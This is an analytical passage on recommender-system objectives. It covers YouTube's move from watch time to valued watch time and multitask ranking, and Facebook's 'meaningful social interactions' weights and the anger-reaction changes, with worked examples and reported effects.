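Here E[T] is the average number of minutes watched per impression, counting impressions without a click as zero, and k/N is the click rate. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) puts YouTube's click rate at around 1%, so the denominator is about 0.99 and the odds exceed the expected watch time by only about 1%. With weighting, p is no longer the probability of a click, but the odds are a usable estimate of minutes watched per impression.

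Suppose YouTube has shown each of three videos 1,000 times (the numbers are invented). The first is a clip with a misleading thumbnail, and people who click on it stop watching after half a minute. The second is a three-minute song that everyone who clicks hears to the end. The third is a 40-minute lecture that people watch for 12 minutes on average.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Expected minutes per impression | Learned odds |
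|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading clip | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.020 | 20 / 960 = 0.021 |
| Song | 30 | 3 | 90 | 0.090 | 90 / 970 = 0.093 |
| Lecture | 10 | 12 | 120 | 0.120 | 120 / 990 = 0.121 |

Ranking by clicks puts the clip first and the lecture last. Ranking by expected watch time reverses the order, even though the lecture gets a quarter of the clip's clicks. The clip falls to the bottom, as Goodrow intended. But the lecture also ranks above the song, although its viewers stopped with 70% left and the song's viewers stayed to the end.

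Expected watch time is the click rate multiplied by the minutes watched per click, so a tempting thumbnail still helps a video. Doubling the click rate raises the video's score as much as doubling the minutes per click. Crude deception fails because the misleading clip would need a click rate of 24% to match the lecture, but a mild exaggeration that attracts more clicks and loses few minutes would succeed. Gielen similarly told publishers that a great thumbnail and title were the surest way to get someone to start watching.

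The training target also differs from the objective YouTube had announced in August 2012. It credits a video with the minutes spent watching it, whereas YouTube had promised to count the videos watched afterwards too. A short tutorial that leads to an hour of further viewing therefore gets little credit in training. Covington and colleagues kept adjusting the final ranking formula through A/B tests, so the formula could reflect later viewing, but they describe it as generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression.

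The method also depends on people choosing what to click. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out that clicks are missing or unreliable on apps where videos fill the screen and play automatically. Zhan and colleagues adapted the method for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, by treating the longest-watched 40% of impressions as clicks. That sets k/N at 0.4, which makes the odds two-thirds higher than expected watch time, so the team had to correct for the difference.

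### What else watch time rewarded

When watch time is the objective, a video's length matters, because one play of a three-minute song can add only about three minutes. YouTube had told creators in March 2012 that it didn't matter whether a video lasted a minute or an hour.

The best documented case of this comes from Kuaishou. Zhan and colleagues found in more than 20 billion records that people spent more time watching longer videos. Over 11 months of trying to raise watch time, the platform showed users more and more of these videos. Part of the shift came from prediction errors. Longer videos got larger weights in training and, as the system showed them more, made up more of its training data, so the model's predictions for short videos became less accurate.

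Zhan and colleagues corrected this by sorting videos into groups of similar length. Their model predicts how long a user will watch a video compared with how long people usually watch videos in the same group, then converts that prediction back into minutes. Kuaishou adopted the method, and viewing increased. So the company had been showing people some long videos when other videos would have served its own objective better.

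But a perfectly accurate forecast of minutes watched would still favour the lecture over the song, an effect Zhan and colleagues deliberately kept. To counter it, *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) proposes estimating how long someone would have watched if the video had been long enough, instead of predicting minutes watched. If a listener would happily have heard ten minutes of a three-minute song, her recorded watch time understates her interest.

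Kuaishou's results don't show how much longer YouTube's recommended videos became, since the two products work differently. The August 2012 post shows that some YouTube creators made longer videos because they expected a reward, but not how many did so or whether they were rewarded.

The more serious criticism is that optimizing for watch time favoured sensational and extreme videos, because outrage keeps people watching. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* collects several accounts of this. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci watched recordings of Donald Trump's rallies in 2016, and YouTube soon suggested white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. YouTube directed a Brazilian teenager looking for guitar videos to a guitar teacher who also posted far-right tirades. These accounts show that the recommender sometimes suggested such videos, but not how often, or whether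 a system that maximized clicks would have suggested fewer. Extremist videos were on YouTube well before the change, and researchers were already studying jihadist material there in 2008.

The essay also cites a Bloomberg report that gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. In about 2018, a YouTube employee grouped "alt-right" videos into an imaginary category and found that its engagement matched that of music, sports and gaming. If those videos held people's attention that well, a recommender optimized for watch time would tend to promote them. But some of that engagement may have come from the recommender showing the videos widely. Later studies conflict on whether YouTube steers people towards extreme material, so the effect of the 2012 decision on such material remains conjecture.

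### How YouTube found its mistakes

YouTube's recommender increased whichever metric it was set to maximize, first views and then watch time. Maximizing views also led to misleading videos and frustrated viewers. The side effects of maximizing watch time included a sudden loss of income for some creators and an incentive to make longer videos.

Goodrow's team discovered the problem with views by reading through individual sessions, because every metric the company used to judge itself was improving. Anyone who looked at a failed search for a boxing match could see that it had failed. Viewing that people later regret is harder to detect, as at Netflix, so much of the public criticism of watch time came from journalists, researchers and users.

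YouTube used the view-maximizing system of 2011 to choose suggestions for about a year, and kept its old search ranking for another seven months. About half of that first year passed between Goodrow's email and the launch, so persuading colleagues took at least as long as finding the fault. YouTube's own managers made the decision to switch to watch time, which remained the leading measure for much longer. The company later added viewer surveys, but in April 2019, seven years after the switch, Fortune (2019) reported that the company had still not settled how a proposed replacement, "quality watch time", would work.

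Courts have since begun to examine the billion-hour goal. In February 2026, Goodrow testified in Los Angeles, where a young woman was suing YouTube and Meta over harm to her mental health. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) quotes him telling the jury that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" and reports him saying that it aims to give people value. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ranking system Covington and colleagues described in 2016, although YouTube's team sometimes accepted less watch time in exchange for quality.

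The jury found Meta and YouTube liable, and the judge refused to set aside the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The case also covered Instagram, autoplay and other features, so the verdict is not evidence about optimizing for watch time alone. YouTube appealed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

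## YouTube after watch time: asking viewers whether they were satisfied

Watch time measures how long someone watched a video, but not whether they were glad they watched it. Goodrow had made watch time the recommender's objective in 2012. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, he admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. The 2012 objective counted an hour of either equally. YouTube therefore began asking viewers what they thought of videos they had watched, and used their answers in ranking.

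A company spokeswoman said that YouTube changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, report that YouTube judged satisfaction by signs including surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

### Valued watch time

In the surveys, YouTube asks people to rate a video from one to five stars. It also asks why they gave a very low or a high rating, for example whether the video was inspiring or meaningful. Only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars counts as what Goodrow calls "valued watchtime".

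Suppose one viewer watches a video for 20 minutes and gives it three stars, another watches for 10 minutes and gives it five, and a third watches for 5 minutes and gives it four. The total is 35 minutes of watch time but only 15 minutes of valued watch time. The cut-off is crude, since raising a rating from one star to three adds nothing, while raising it from three to four adds the full watch time. Long videos also keep their advantage, because 12 minutes spent watching a lecture rated four stars adds four times as much as a three-minute song rated five.

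Viewers don't rate most of the videos they watch, so YouTube trained a model on the existing ratings and uses it to predict the missing ones. It tests the model by comparing its predictions with ratings kept out of the training data. Ratings also help YouTube interpret other behaviour. If someone shares every video she watches, including those she gives one or two stars, the system learns to give her shares little weight.

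### Predicting engagement and satisfaction separately

Goodrow doesn't explain how predicted satisfaction and watch time combine into a ranking. The fullest public description of such a system is *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhao, Hong and colleagues at Google. Their system ranks a few hundred candidate videos to suggest to someone already watching a YouTube video. For each candidate, it predicts engagement, such as whether the viewer will click and how long she will watch, and satisfaction, such as whether she will like the video and what rating she will give it.

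A single neural network makes all these predictions, because running a separate one for each would cost too much. But sharing can make the predictions worse. A lurid thumbnail may be good evidence that someone will click and also good evidence that she will give a low rating, so the two tasks need to use the same information differently. The team's solution was to divide part of the network into several smaller networks, called experts, and let each task blend them in its own proportions. For task k,

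blend for task k = Σ (gₖᵢ × eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the output of expert i, and gₖᵢ is that expert's share of the blend for task k. The shares for each task add up to 1, and the network learns to set them separately for each user and video. Another small network for each task turns the blend into a prediction.

Zhao and colleagues tested this design on live traffic against an ordinary shared network that needed 3.7 million multiplications. They measured engagement by time spent watching recommended videos and satisfaction by survey ratings.

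| Network | Multiplications | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, enlarged | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Some of the improvement came from using a larger network. The larger network with experts gained 0.35 percentage points more engagement and 1.18 more satisfaction than the larger one without them. Both measures rose in every test, so better predictions allowed YouTube to increase satisfaction without giving up watch time. But because all the networks compared already predicted satisfaction, the results don't show what happened when YouTube first added it to the ranking.

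To produce a final score, the system combines the predictions by what the paper calls weighted multiplication, and engineers tune the weights by hand. The paper doesn't print the formula. A natural reading is that the system raises each prediction to a power, its weight, and multiplies the results:

score = (predicted minutes)ᵃ × (predicted stars)ᵇ

In an invented example, one video is predicted to get 6 minutes of viewing and 2.5 stars, and another 4 minutes and 4.5 stars. If a is 1 and b is 0, only minutes matter and the first video wins by 6 to 4. If both weights are 1, the second wins by 18 to 15. With a kept at 1, the order changes when b is about 0.69. Even if the predictions are perfect, somebody at YouTube has to decide how much stars count relative to minutes.

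The team also corrected for a video's position in the list of suggestions. People click on the first suggestion partly because it is first, so a model trained on those clicks will overestimate the appeal of videos that the system had already ranked highly. During training, a small side network estimates how much of the response comes from the video's position and the user's device. The system leaves position out when it ranks videos for a new visit.

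Suppose first place doubles the odds of a click. A video with odds of 0.04 in first place would have odds of only 0.02 without that boost, so it should rank below a video with odds of 0.03 in a lower position that gave no boost. In live tests, this method increased engagement by 0.24%, whereas giving the main network the position as another input reduced it by 0.07%.

Google has continued to use this general approach. In *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*, Gilmer, Wei and colleagues (2023) again describe a YouTube ranking model that makes several predictions. They worked on keeping its training from breaking down as such models grew larger.

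### The search for "quality watch time"

YouTube also looked for a better company metric. Between 2017 and 2019, it introduced two internal measures, according to people who described the plans to Bergen and Shaw. One was total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify viewing that did more than keep people on their phones. Together the measures affected recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to creators.

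YouTube still hadn't settled on a definition by April 2019, partly for technical reasons. Reza Zadeh, who ran a company selling video-analysis software, told Bergen and Shaw that software could find every video about the moon landing but couldn't reliably identify which ones denied it had happened. YouTube relied on human reviewers for such distinctions. It also faced a commercial risk, because it earned most of its revenue from advertising and did best when people watched as much as possible.

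No public account seems to explain what became of quality watch time. Two years later, Goodrow described a measure with a similar name, valued watch time, but he doesn't say that it grew out of the earlier one. Valued watch time depends on the viewer's own opinion, while quality watch time was also meant to favour videos acceptable to the wider public and to advertisers, who may reject videos that viewers love.

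### How well a star rating stands for satisfaction

A star rating is a stated preference, so it gives YouTube information that watch time alone doesn't, but it is still a proxy. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues note that platforms usually survey only a very small fraction of users, that wording and context can change the answers, and that people tend to give answers others would approve of. Demographic groups may also use the same scale differently.

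The people who answer may not be typical either. If 2% of viewers respond, and 80% of them are satisfied but only 60% of the others are, overall satisfaction is 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.4%. A model trained on the responses could predict 80%, and YouTube's check against held-back answers would appear to confirm it, since those answers come from the same 2%. This error wouldn't affect the ranking if it were the same size for every video, but it may differ because some creators' fans are much keener to give their opinions than other creators' fans.

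Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, described that problem to Bergen and Shaw using the example of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. People who choose to watch an extremist channel mostly approve of it. Opponents can distort the figures in the other direction. In December 2018, a great many users disliked YouTube's own review of the year to protest its policies for creators. Goodrow accepts that satisfaction isn't enough by itself and says YouTube can overrule it, for example by demoting videos that claim the Earth is flat.

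A rating of one video also leaves out what the viewer thinks of the whole evening. Someone can give four stars to each of ten videos and still wish she had gone to bed after the third. Stray and colleagues (2021) cite research in which many people reported watching more television than they approved of in retrospect. They suggest showing users a summary of the past month and asking how well that month matched their goals. This would come closer to measuring the regret Goodrow described, but it would produce far fewer answers and make it harder to tell which videos were responsible.

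Predicting survey answers adds errors of its own. The usual method predicts a person's answer from her behaviour, so if the model relies heavily on how long people watch, its predictions may largely reflect watch time. Ranking makes these errors worse by selecting the videos with the highest scores, many of which the model will have overrated. Stray and colleagues therefore recommend continually comparing predictions with real answers. YouTube says it does this, but it hasn't published how large the errors are.

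### What happens when viewers say no

Outsiders can test YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommendations, though not its surveys. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, ran the largest such test. Its *Quantitative study* reports that 22,722 volunteers took part between December 2021 and June 2022 by installing a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. The extension randomly assigned each person to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested" message, a "Don't recommend channel" message, an instruction to remove the video from the person's watch history, or nothing.

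Mozilla then counted "bad recommendations", meaning videos too similar to one that the participant had rejected. Research assistants compared more than 44,000 pairs of rejected and later recommended videos. Among pairs with a high risk of being similar, Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports how many bad recommendations each control prevented:

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
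| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

One participant removed a medical video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch. A week later YouTube was recommending one about a father who ate packets of silica gel for breakfast, and similar videos were still appearing three months later.

Unwanted videos were less common than these percentages might suggest. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that without any feedback to YouTube, about 2.3% of all pairs were bad. The definition is also strict, counting any similar video after a single rejection, even if the participant had since chosen to watch more of the same kind. Tubefilter (2022) adds that the volunteers may not have been representative, and that Mozilla competes with Google in browsers.

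YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez objected that Mozilla's study ignored how YouTube's systems worked. According to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, she said viewers could block a video or channel, but the controls deliberately did not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. Her reply explains part of Mozilla's result and confirms that YouTube limits how far a viewer's stated wishes can change the feed.

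One button worked much better in a more controlled experiment. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) created simulated users that each watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as atheism critical of religion, and then tried to get rid of that topic. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. But no method had much effect on the suggestions beside a playing video, where Zhao and colleagues' system operated. According to YouTube's help pages, the video now playing is the main signal for those suggestions.

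The gap between the two findings about "Not interested", 11% and 88%, may partly reflect how the button was used. The simulated users pressed it whenever the topic appeared and did nothing else. Mozilla's participants who rejected anything did so about five times each on average, over several months, while continuing to use YouTube normally. Persistent feedback seems able to clear a topic from the homepage, but an occasional click has little influence compared with everything a person watches.

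In a survey of 300 American users, Liu and colleagues found that 44% had not known YouTube's "Not interested" button existed. Mozilla found that its own, more convenient button roughly doubled the rate of feedback, with no significant change in how much people watched. How much YouTube learns about what people don't want therefore depends partly on where it puts the buttons.

### What YouTube says it optimizes now

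YouTube's recent statements describe a longer-term aim. A YouTube help page from 2026 says the algorithm is meant to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". YouTube's *Search & discovery tips* says the company wants people to watch more videos they enjoy so that they return regularly. In 2025 Todd Beaupré, who leads YouTube's work on growth and discovery, said the company was trying to understand how viewers felt as well as what they did, Search Engine Journal reported.

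In an interview that YouTube published in September 2026, Beaupré said that no single metric indicated value well. He said YouTube did not want to assume that all time spent watching was valuable, since people may keep watching for a payoff that never comes. As PPC Land reports, he also said that how much each signal mattered varied between people, and even for the same person at different times. Minutes watched may matter more on a television, and a like may be more informative on a phone, where it is easier to give. He did not publish any weights or results.

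YouTube says it takes much the same approach to Shorts, its TikTok-style vertical videos. According to True Future Media's *Understanding the YouTube Shorts algorithm*, YouTube's guidance lists how many people chose to view a Short, how long they stayed, what percentage they watched, their likes, and their answers to surveys after watching. YouTube removed the dislike button from Shorts in 2026, saying experiments showed that simpler controls helped people give more specific feedback. "Not interested" and "Don't recommend this channel" remain in a menu, according to PPC Land.

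Watch time still matters commercially to YouTube. In December 2025, PPC Land quoted a statement crediting "our recommendation systems" with "robust watch time growth" in Shorts and on televisions, which the statement called key areas for making money. YouTube now optimizes for satisfaction as well as watch time, and only the company knows which counts for more when they conflict.

### Whether satisfaction gave YouTube more control

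Survey ratings rose as planned in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and watch time also rose. YouTube has not published figures for valued watch time over the years, so outsiders cannot tell whether viewers have become more satisfied since 2016. Other effects are just as hard to establish. Beaupré says that YouTube recommends longer videos because people watching on televisions want them, but he gave no data separating that demand from the recommender's own influence.

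According to Goodrow, YouTube recognized the weakness of watch time on its own. Outside pressure also contributed, at least to the search for a new company metric, which coincided with a series of scandals and an advertiser boycott that began in March 2017. The recommender had run on watch time for about four years before the change in 2016, and the broader metric was still unfinished three years later. YouTube's managers made all these decisions, and they could reduce the weight on satisfaction at any time. Viewers would have no direct way of finding out.

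## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula

YouTube tried to compensate for the weaknesses of watch time by asking viewers to rate videos. In January 2018, Facebook also moved away from time spent, but it did so by rewarding interactions between people, such as commenting on a friend's post. It called these "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and assigned a number of points to each kind. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents that showed the point values and what employees thought of them.

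### Why Facebook changed its objective

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less during 2017. They had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and nothing the company tried had reversed that. The company feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook altogether, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the documents.

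A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that video and other professional material was part of the problem. In a May 2018 presentation, an employee had argued that ranking itself contributed. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes the employee's argument that a good ranking algorithm hides the posts of friends who don't interest you, so adding a friend has no downside. According to the employee, people therefore add friends they barely know and share fewer personal things. Colleagues disagreed, but if the employee was right, new weights could not have fully solved the problem.

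Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall. Product managers' goal changed from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Mosseri (2018), the head of the News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends and rank those higher. People would see less from publishers and businesses. Facebook would also keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

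The company also had a business reason. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

Time spent on Facebook had begun to fall before the company introduced the MSI formula in early 2018. Facebook (2018) reported that changes in the last quarter of 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day, although revenue for the quarter was 47% higher than a year earlier. The BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* puts the cut at about 5%. Across 1.4 billion daily users, the cut averages about two minutes each. Computerworld reported that daily users in the United States and Canada also fell that quarter, from 185 million to 184 million, but the formula cannot have caused either decline.

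### The points and the multipliers

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an article for CNN Business, gives the weights from an internal note of December 2017:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had about five or more different words, and a message or reshare could also qualify with a photo or video. Shorter comments earned less, but even a single full stop earned 15 points until 2020, according to the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Metz reports that replies to event invitations earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 5 for some replies and 30 for others.

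Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how closely the two people were connected. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Metz gives no multiplier for friends, so the example below uses 1.

Facebook added up the points across the platform to judge whether the change was working, and it organized the feed to produce as many of them as possible. MSI was therefore both a team metric and a large part of the value model. The full ranking score also included other terms and separate demotions for posts the system classified as harmful.

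Suppose Facebook can show a user either a friend's photo of her new puppy or a post blaming immigrants for a housing shortage. The invented figures below are the interactions Facebook predicts for every 1,000 times it shows each post.

| | Puppy photograph | Housing post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point) | 40 | 8 |
| Reactions (5 points) | 6, all "love" | 12, all "angry" |
| Plain reshares (5 points) | 1 | 4 |
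| Significant comments (30 points) | 2 | 7 |
| All interactions | 49 | 31 |
| Points | 40 + 30 + 5 + 60 = 135 | 8 + 60 + 20 + 210 = 298 |

The photograph gets more responses, but the housing post gets more than twice as many points. Seven comments account for 210 of its points, and they would count the same whether the commenters agreed with the post or insulted its author.

The multipliers can change which post ranks higher. If all the responses to the housing post are between strangers, it scores 298 × 0.3 = 89 points and ranks below the photograph. If they are between members of a group, it scores 149 and narrowly beats the photograph. If a friend reshares it and people argue with that friend, it can score the full 298. The formula therefore limited arguments between strangers much more than arguments among friends over a reshared post.

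### How Facebook justified the weights

The team had little more than a month to set the weights. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of the countries with the most Facebook users, asking "what feedback they find meaningful to give and to receive". People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and this finding helped Facebook adjust the multipliers. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still gave a reshare with a few words added as many points as a thoughtful comment.

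The team also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. The weights therefore reflected partly what people found meaningful and partly what would make them post again. A hostile comment might well prompt someone to post again even if they didn't find it meaningful.

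Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research institute, told Metz that the research looked quite limited, since the note mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media at the University of Massachusetts, thought a change this large needed "thousands of different ways of testing it". A Facebook spokeswoman replied that significant internal and external research had led to MSI, and that the company had tested it three times at different strengths on a subset of users. She said it was no "sea change", because ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account.

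Before launch, at least one employee asked whether awarding five points for a reaction would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to a screenshot described by Nieman Lab (2021). Merrill and Oremus report that a colleague said it was possible.

### What happened to Facebook's own measures

Tests in August 2018 found that the formula had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. In November 2019, researchers wrote that MSI had been "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including revenue and time spent on the feed. Hagey and Horwitz report that total time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Time on the feed could improve while total time fell because people also use other parts of Facebook.

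The benefits were uneven and did not last. By April 2018 the company had found MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more recommended video. By early 2019, Metz reports, the ranking team no longer thought pursuing MSI was a good way to increase visits to Facebook and expected more from improving how it ranked public posts.

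Data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many thought their feeds had got worse. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and those posts were also more trustworthy. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the harm from giving comments and reshares extra weight outweighed that benefit. Researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

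### How publishers and parties adapted

Many publishers lost visitors, as Facebook had warned they would. Between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018, total traffic fell by 53% at the local news site Topix, 46% at Breitbart, 13% at BuzzFeed and 12% at ABC News.

Publishers could limit the damage by provoking comments. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were doing best. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacks on BuzzFeed or arguments about race. If every comment had earned the full 30 points, the comments alone would have counted as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed had trouble reaching readers with posts about animals and self-care, and Peretti said his staff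 felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so it had an interest in complaining. But that November, Facebook's researchers found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, as did posts linking to 13 other popular publishers and sites. An inflammatory headline could cause both the comments and the clicks, so the finding doesn't prove that MSI created the pattern. It does show that publishers could benefit from hostility, and the memo warned that some would do so in ways that harmed their audience.

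Political parties described similar pressure. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80%, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

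This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on parties' accounts of themselves, and blaming Facebook is a convenient excuse for an ugly campaign. The outside figures are no more conclusive. The risk-protection firm Constella found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, but the dispute could explain the rise. A year after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that divisive topics were prominent and angry reactions dominated many publishers' pages, according to Nieman Lab's *One year in*. But American politics was also angry for other reasons at the time.

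### Cutting the weight of an angry reaction

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Angry reactions were "much more frequent" on five kinds of problematic post, including political misinformation and anti-vaccine posts.

The "angry" reaction was rare overall. Users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At five points per reaction and one per like, "angry" would have earned about 2 billion points, compared with 55 billion for "love" and 63 billion for likes. It mattered because it was concentrated on particular posts, whose scores it could raise substantially. Zuckerberg had told a user that people could click "angry" to show that they disliked something, although doing so led Facebook to show them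 more posts like it.

Facebook reduced the weight in stages. The last two columns below show the scores for the puppy photograph and the housing post at each stage, assuming the points for comments, likes and reshares stayed the same.

| Date | "Angry" | "Love" | Puppy photograph | Housing post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 5 | 5 | 135 | 298 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 4 | 129 | 286 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 114 | 256 |
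| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 117 | 238 |

In this example, the cuts that applied to every reaction didn't help the photograph, because they reduced the points for love and anger equally. The ratio of the housing post's score to the photograph's rose slightly, from 2.21 to 2.25. It fell only when Facebook gave different emotions different weights, and even then the housing post stayed well ahead because of its comments.

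Employees had proposed separate weights much earlier. In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, though it is unclear where the company used it. A proposal circulating by July would have treated several reactions as plain likes or ignored them. One employee argued that this would be easier and raise "fewer policy concerns" than trying to identify toxic comments. At the last minute, Facebook dropped the plan to apply such measures worldwide. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution" had won, and the company did not distinguish between emotions.

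One reason for the caution was that, as employees pointed out, anger is a core human emotion, and posts that make people angry may be essential to a protest movement against a corrupt government. A weight of zero removes the boost from angry reactions for a true report of police brutality as well as a false one. But giving anger the same weight as other emoji reactions was also a judgement about emotions, since it made one person's anger count as much as five people's likes.

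Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. The team asked the communications department whether giving "angry" 0 or 0.5 points would be "more externally defendable", and made its choice by the end of July 2020. In September, Facebook told staff that "angry" would count for zero from around the start of October. It also raised "sad" to two points and stopped counting single-character comments.

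Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. They don't say how large the improvement was, and some of it may have come from other weights that Facebook changed at the same time. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes their article for implying that Facebook had set out to reward anger. Engineers had given every new reaction the same five points because each seemed to express a stronger feeling than a like, but the company had said publicly only that reactions would count "a little more than likes".

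### When demotion failed

Facebook also used overrides to push harmful posts down the feed, for instance by halving their scores. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, and halving a score that high still left it easily enough to reach the top of the feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

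To encourage live video, Facebook also let the format's weight in the formula go as high as 600, which helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. The company capped the weight at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

### Predicted onward sharing

Another part of the formula, "downstream MSI", counted interactions by people further along a chain of reshares. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of writing a significant comment on a post, which adds 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points to its score for her. She also has a 1% chance of resharing it, and her reshare would draw four significant comments from her friends. That adds 0.01 × 4 × 30 = 1.2 points. In this example, the system shows her the post mainly because of how her friends would respond if she reshared it.

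In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted the item. Such posts could go viral before Facebook could catch the harmful ones. Researchers later concentrated on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that cutting it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

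The integrity team, which was responsible for the quality and trustworthiness of content, wanted to extend the change to other topics. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented the proposal to Zuckerberg and reported in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing it but didn't think Facebook "could go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The proposed correction therefore couldn't materially lower MSI, even though the employees who proposed it thought some of what MSI counted was harmful.

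Removing downstream MSI from posts on every topic had a practical advantage over removing it only from civic posts, because Facebook's software often failed to recognize civic posts in many countries at risk of violence. For Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an integrity team planned to remove predicted onward sharing from all content for some users in most of those countries. For other groups, it would limit the speed of reshares or demote posts that had already been reshared two or more times in a chain. The team also thought these measures would be easier to defend because nobody had to judge individual posts. It planned to run the test for a month and track inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and visits.

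In August 2021, more than a year after Zuckerberg's decision, Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of feed ranking, said the company had come to feel that for sensitive subjects like politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

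### How Facebook answered the reports

Facebook defended its motives and the formula. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Backstrom said that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce those problems as efficiently as possible. Spokesperson Dani Lever told the Post that MSI was meant to improve people's experience by favouring posts that start conversations between family and friends. She said Facebook was still working to understand what gives people bad experiences so it could show less of it, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

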